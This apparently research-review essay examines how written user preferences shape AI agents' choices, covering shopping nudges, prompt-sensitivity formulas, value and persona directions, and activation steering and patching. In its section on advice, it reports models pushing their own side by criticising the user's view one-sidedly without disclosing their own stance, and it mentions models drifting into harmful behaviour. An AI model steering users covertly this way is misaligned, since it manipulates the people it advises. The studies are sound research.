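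When an agent bargains, the price also depends on the other side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, using prompts based on interviews with those employees. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices, and they didn't affect the chance of a sale.

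The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy, and it stayed in character through its negotiations. An agent told to haggle harder might therefore have done so without getting a better price, so its offers would be better evidence of how it interpreted the instruction than the final price. The comparison is also between different people with different goods. Isolating the effect of the instruction would require two versions of one person's prompt.

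### Ratings and nudges against a stated preference

Besides the person's described preferences, prices, ratings and reviews can also influence which product an agent chooses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents respond to these signals in the expected directions, but how strongly they respond varies widely between models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such signals conflict with a preference.

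The agents compared two similar products on a shopping site and put one in the cart. The researchers added short persuasive messages, or nudges, to some product pages, saying for example that experts recommend the product or that it is a best seller. The table shows how much each signal raised the chance of choosing a product when the agent knew nothing about the user.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Nudge |
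|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 points | 37 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 points | 31 points |
| GPT-5 | 62 points | 13 points |
| 30 people | 5 points (not significant) | 10 points |

A single sentence about the user could override these signals. When six of the models were told that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, nudges lost nearly all their effect. When they were told that she values them highly, they chose the recommended product almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. Sentences about price and ratings had similar effects.

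Cherep and colleagues conclude that profiles work like switches rather than fine adjustments. That would be a serious miscalibration, since someone on a tight budget may still pay a dollar more for a much better product. Without a profile, the models also responded little to the size of a difference, and their choices shifted only modestly even when one product cost twice as much as the other.

But the products in the main experiments were close substitutes, with ratings at most ten percentage points apart, so a shopper on a tight budget might sensibly take the cheaper one every time. The agents also had to choose one of two products, mostly at a low temperature, so even a small change in how a model weighs them could flip nearly all its choices. And each preference had only two possible sentences, one in each direction, and neither was mild. Adding a milder sentence, such as "slightly prefers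 cheaper products", and pairing cheap products with much better, more expensive ones would show whether the models can make a trade-off or only follow whichever preference the profile mentions.

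## What competes with the description inside the model

A written preference can affect a booking only through the model's activations. At each token, the activations are a list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B). Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into this list and passes on the updated version. The last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token.

We can think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the points for profiles that contain "prefers quiet hotels" have a different average from the points for the same profiles without that sentence. The line from one average to the other gives a direction. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's point lies along this direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations.

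These numbers depend on the meaning of the description, but also on its exact wording, tendencies the model learned in training, and the side the model takes on a question.

### Why a paraphrase can change the output

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a formula for how much a rewording can matter. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be a model's activations, at the same layer, for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(*y* | *h*) be the probability of the next token *y*. If the two points are close together, then approximately

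|log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

The left side is the change in the output. On the right, the first factor is the output's sensitivity to a small change in the activations, in the direction where it is most sensitive, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. If the product is close to zero, the rewording can't change the output much.

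Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 phrasings of the instructions for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between phrasings grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70. The sensitivity fell, but the product of the two still rose. They contrasted this with an image classifier whose middle layers pull pictures of the same class together, and concluded that language models instead spread out prompts with the same meaning.

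The comparison is shaky because the image network's activations were rescaled to a standard length, but the language models' apparently were not. Distances between activations can grow just because the activations are larger. The product of distance and sensitivity avoids this problem, since activations that are ten times larger make the output a tenth as sensitive to each unit of change.

But a rising product doesn't explain the sensitivity either. The left side of the formula compares the same two outputs at every layer, so its value doesn't change. If the approximation held at any one layer, a small product there would be enough to keep the outputs similar. The limit is also far above the typical effect. With 3,000 activations, a change in a random direction would usually have about 2% of the maximum effect.

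A more direct test was to overwrite one prompt's activations with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between phrasings by 2.49 on average, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting reduced the difference to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 when done halfway through and 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. Some reduction was inevitable, since copying all the activations would have made the outputs identical. The test confirms that the difference in output passes through these activations, but it doesn't show which part of them carries it.

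Some of the sensitivity to phrasing comes from how the prompts end. Several of the 12 phrasings end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, while others stop after the last option. This may help explain why the phrasing accounted for more of the variation in the output than the question did in nine of the 11 models. In a separate comparison, typing errors usually changed the activations most, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation. Replacing one to three words with equivalents usually changed them least, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who rewords a profile carefully.

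### Values by default and values on request

A model giving career advice may stress achievement because its system prompt says to, or without any instruction. Han and colleagues looked for internal components behind each case. They collected responses to 26,334 real user queries, once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. GPT-4o mini then sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. The direction for a value is

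*v* = average activations when the value is expressed − average activations when it is not.

Each of Schwartz's ten values had a default direction and a prompted direction, which pointed partly the same way. This overlap seems to be meaningful, because related values had similar shared components, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. More neurons (the individual units within a layer) lined up with the shared component than with the component unique to either direction. But an automatic method found a link to values in only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons.

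Han and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each direction, both before and after removing its overlap with the other. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
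| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

After the overlap between the prompted and default directions was removed, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the default direction kept 27%. Han and colleagues infer that a prompt adds something beyond what the two directions share. In free-form answers, however, both directions kept about half of their effect, so the difference may depend on the questionnaire format.

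Amplifying neurons produced similar results in this model. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-only neurons and 0.39 for the default-only ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all three interventions lowered the average score.

To find out what a prompt adds, the researchers subtracted each default direction from the corresponding prompted direction. The ten differences pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.48), even though some of the values conflict. The researchers interpret the common part as a general tendency to comply with instructions. Steering along it made models better at using the requested gender in translations, a task that has little to do with values. It hardly helped with strict data formats, which may be beyond these models' abilities.

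A push towards compliance could help explain why responses to value prompts sometimes seem exaggerated. The prompted directions also favoured a narrow set of obvious words, such as "success" for achievement. They scored 0.141 on a measure of how widely a direction spreads probability over the vocabulary, compared with 0.313 for the default directions. Directions from prompts that described the behaviour without naming the value still scored only 0.159, so the value's name attracting related words can't be the main cause of the narrowness.

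But Han and colleagues cite earlier work for the exaggeration and don't measure it themselves. Their prompts also described the value as strongly held. One gave it the maximum score of 6, and another had the model "strongly agree" that it prioritises the value, so a forceful response would be faithful to either prompt. Repeating the experiment with "slightly values" would be more informative. If the compliance component stayed at full strength, it might explain why a model treats a mild preference as an order. The experiments also don't test the Grok incident.

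### Can activations predict what a prompt will do?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as empathy or altruism. If a prompt's position along that direction predicted the model's later behaviour, the travel company could check an edited profile before its agent booked anything.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that scores traits from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the last token of a system prompt, before the model replies. To test it, they had Claude Haiku write 25 prompts per trait, five at each of five levels. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination.

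The activations therefore reflect the levels requested in a prompt. This test doesn't show whether the chatbot then follows the prompt, because it compared the scores with the requested levels and not with any replies. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the tool itself fails a test of invariance to rewording.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen2.5-7B play economic games and compared its activations with its choices. Prompts that encouraged altruism moved the activations along an altruism vector, and a judge model rated the answers as more altruistic. But the researchers averaged the activations over the reply itself, so these measurements describe the reply rather than predict it.

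Steering along the altruism vector raised the model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 when it had $100 to share. In a game about trusting a partner who had broken trust, stronger steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It typically sent about $30 and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

The model's default character can also compete with a description. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted directions for hundreds of roles in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. Steering the models slightly away from the assistant made them more likely to take on a prompted role fully, instead of playing it while still identifying as an AI.

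The same study reports that movement along this axis predicts when a model will slip into bizarre or harmful behaviour during a conversation. This connects activations to behaviour, but it concerns drift over a conversation, not the response to an edited profile. A preliminary experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that the same direction represents the user while a model is processing the user's messages. The company could therefore mistake a measurement of its client for a measurement of its agent.

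### When the model takes a side

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice follows the user's opinion or the model's, using 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software and the authority of AI. Each of six models first had to choose between two opposing answers, to show which side it favored. In new conversations, the researchers either asked the model to argue for a given side, or told it which way the user was leaning and asked it to help think the question through.

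Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, where positive numbers support the side the model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* is the score when the user leans against it, then

model's influence = (*a* + *b*)/2

user's influence = (*a* − *b*)/2.

A model that always backed the user at full strength would score 0 and 4, while one that always argued for its own side would score 4 and 0.

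All six models argued for a side almost perfectly when asked to. The user's influence averaged 3.87, and the model's influence was near zero. The table shows the results for the policy questions when the user leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking.

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
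| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

The pull towards the model's side was small on these questions, except in Grok. The pull was more than four times as strong on the moral dilemmas. Across all five subjects, the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side and in 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose a view of its own.

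When the researchers rewrote the questions so that the user faced the decision personally, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average, while the model's influence stayed about the same.

Pushing back isn't necessarily a failure. Someone who is "leaning toward" a view and asks for help thinking it through has invited counterarguments, and some of the questions have a better answer. One question is what an executive should do if they can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. A model that advises against reading them whichever way the user leans scores high for its own influence, but few people would want it to follow the user. The study also used only one wording for each kind of request and didn't test settled tastes, such as a preference for quiet hotels, which give a model less to argue with.

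### Steering against the model's side

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the activations of the three open models. A simple classifier trained on them could detect whether a request matched the model's own side. For Ministral on policy questions, the classifier was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, although Ministral's replies mostly followed the user.

The researchers then used the direction from disagreement to agreement to push the activations against the model's own side. The full push was three times the natural gap between disagreement and agreement. Qwen's replies went from 1.29 in favour of its side to 1.76 against it, and Ministral's reversed too. About half of Ministral's replies became garbled, but a push half as strong kept 96% of them readable and shifted them the same way. Muse's replies shifted much less. An equally strong push in a random direction had almost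 no effect, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause the reversal.

In another version, the researchers pushed only when the user disagreed with the model. This made Qwen's and Ministral's replies follow the user more closely on moral questions, but it hardly changed the replies when the models had to argue for a side they had not chosen. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that models compute their agreement with every request but use it only in some kinds of conversation.

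The last step doesn't follow from this test, which pushed the models towards agreeing with the request. They were already arguing for the requested side at nearly full strength, so they had almost no room to move further, whether or not they were using the signal. Pushing them towards disagreement would show whether the signal can affect such arguments.

### Which internal changes matter

A toy model shows how such evidence can mislead. Suppose an agent has three internal numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*. Its score for a quiet hotel is *u* + *v*, and adding "prefers quiet hotels" to a profile raises *u* and *w* by one each.

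A classifier that reads *w* can detect the sentence perfectly, but *w* has no effect on the score. Steering *v* changes the bookings, but the sentence never changes *v*. The sentence affects the booking only through *u*, which neither experiment would find.

Results from real models also give reason for caution about classifiers. The recommender described in an earlier section kept its rankings even when its internal state moved from romance to crime. Han and colleagues trained classifiers that detected value expression accurately (an F1 score of about 0.95), but steering with them worked less well than steering with the difference in averages. For the prompted values in Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the questionnaire score by 1.87 with the classifiers' directions and by 2.84 with the difference in averages.

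Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it, but a lack of effect can have more than one explanation. When Pradhan and colleagues deleted the agreement direction, the replies stayed the same. They suggest that the model may store the same information in several places. It may instead normally rely on something else that the large push happened to disturb.

Strong steering can also push a model far outside its normal range. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its stated reasons stopped matching its choices. Steering it strongly away from altruism even raised its offers in two games. Effects under those conditions are weak evidence of how a model responds to an ordinary sentence.

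To find the path a written preference takes through the model, researchers must change activations by as much as the text itself does. They could run the booking agent with and without "prefers quiet hotels" in the description and save the activations from both runs. If one component carries the preference, copying its activations from the first run into the second should make the agent book more quiet hotels. Copying them from the second run into the first should remove the preference's effect, unless another component carries the same information.

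Liu and Chu's overwriting test comes closest because it uses activations from a real prompt, but it copies too much at once to separate meaning from wording. The researcher could separate them by repeating the copying with a paraphrase that doesn't contain "quiet". A component that carries the client's meaning should affect the bookings about equally with either sentence.
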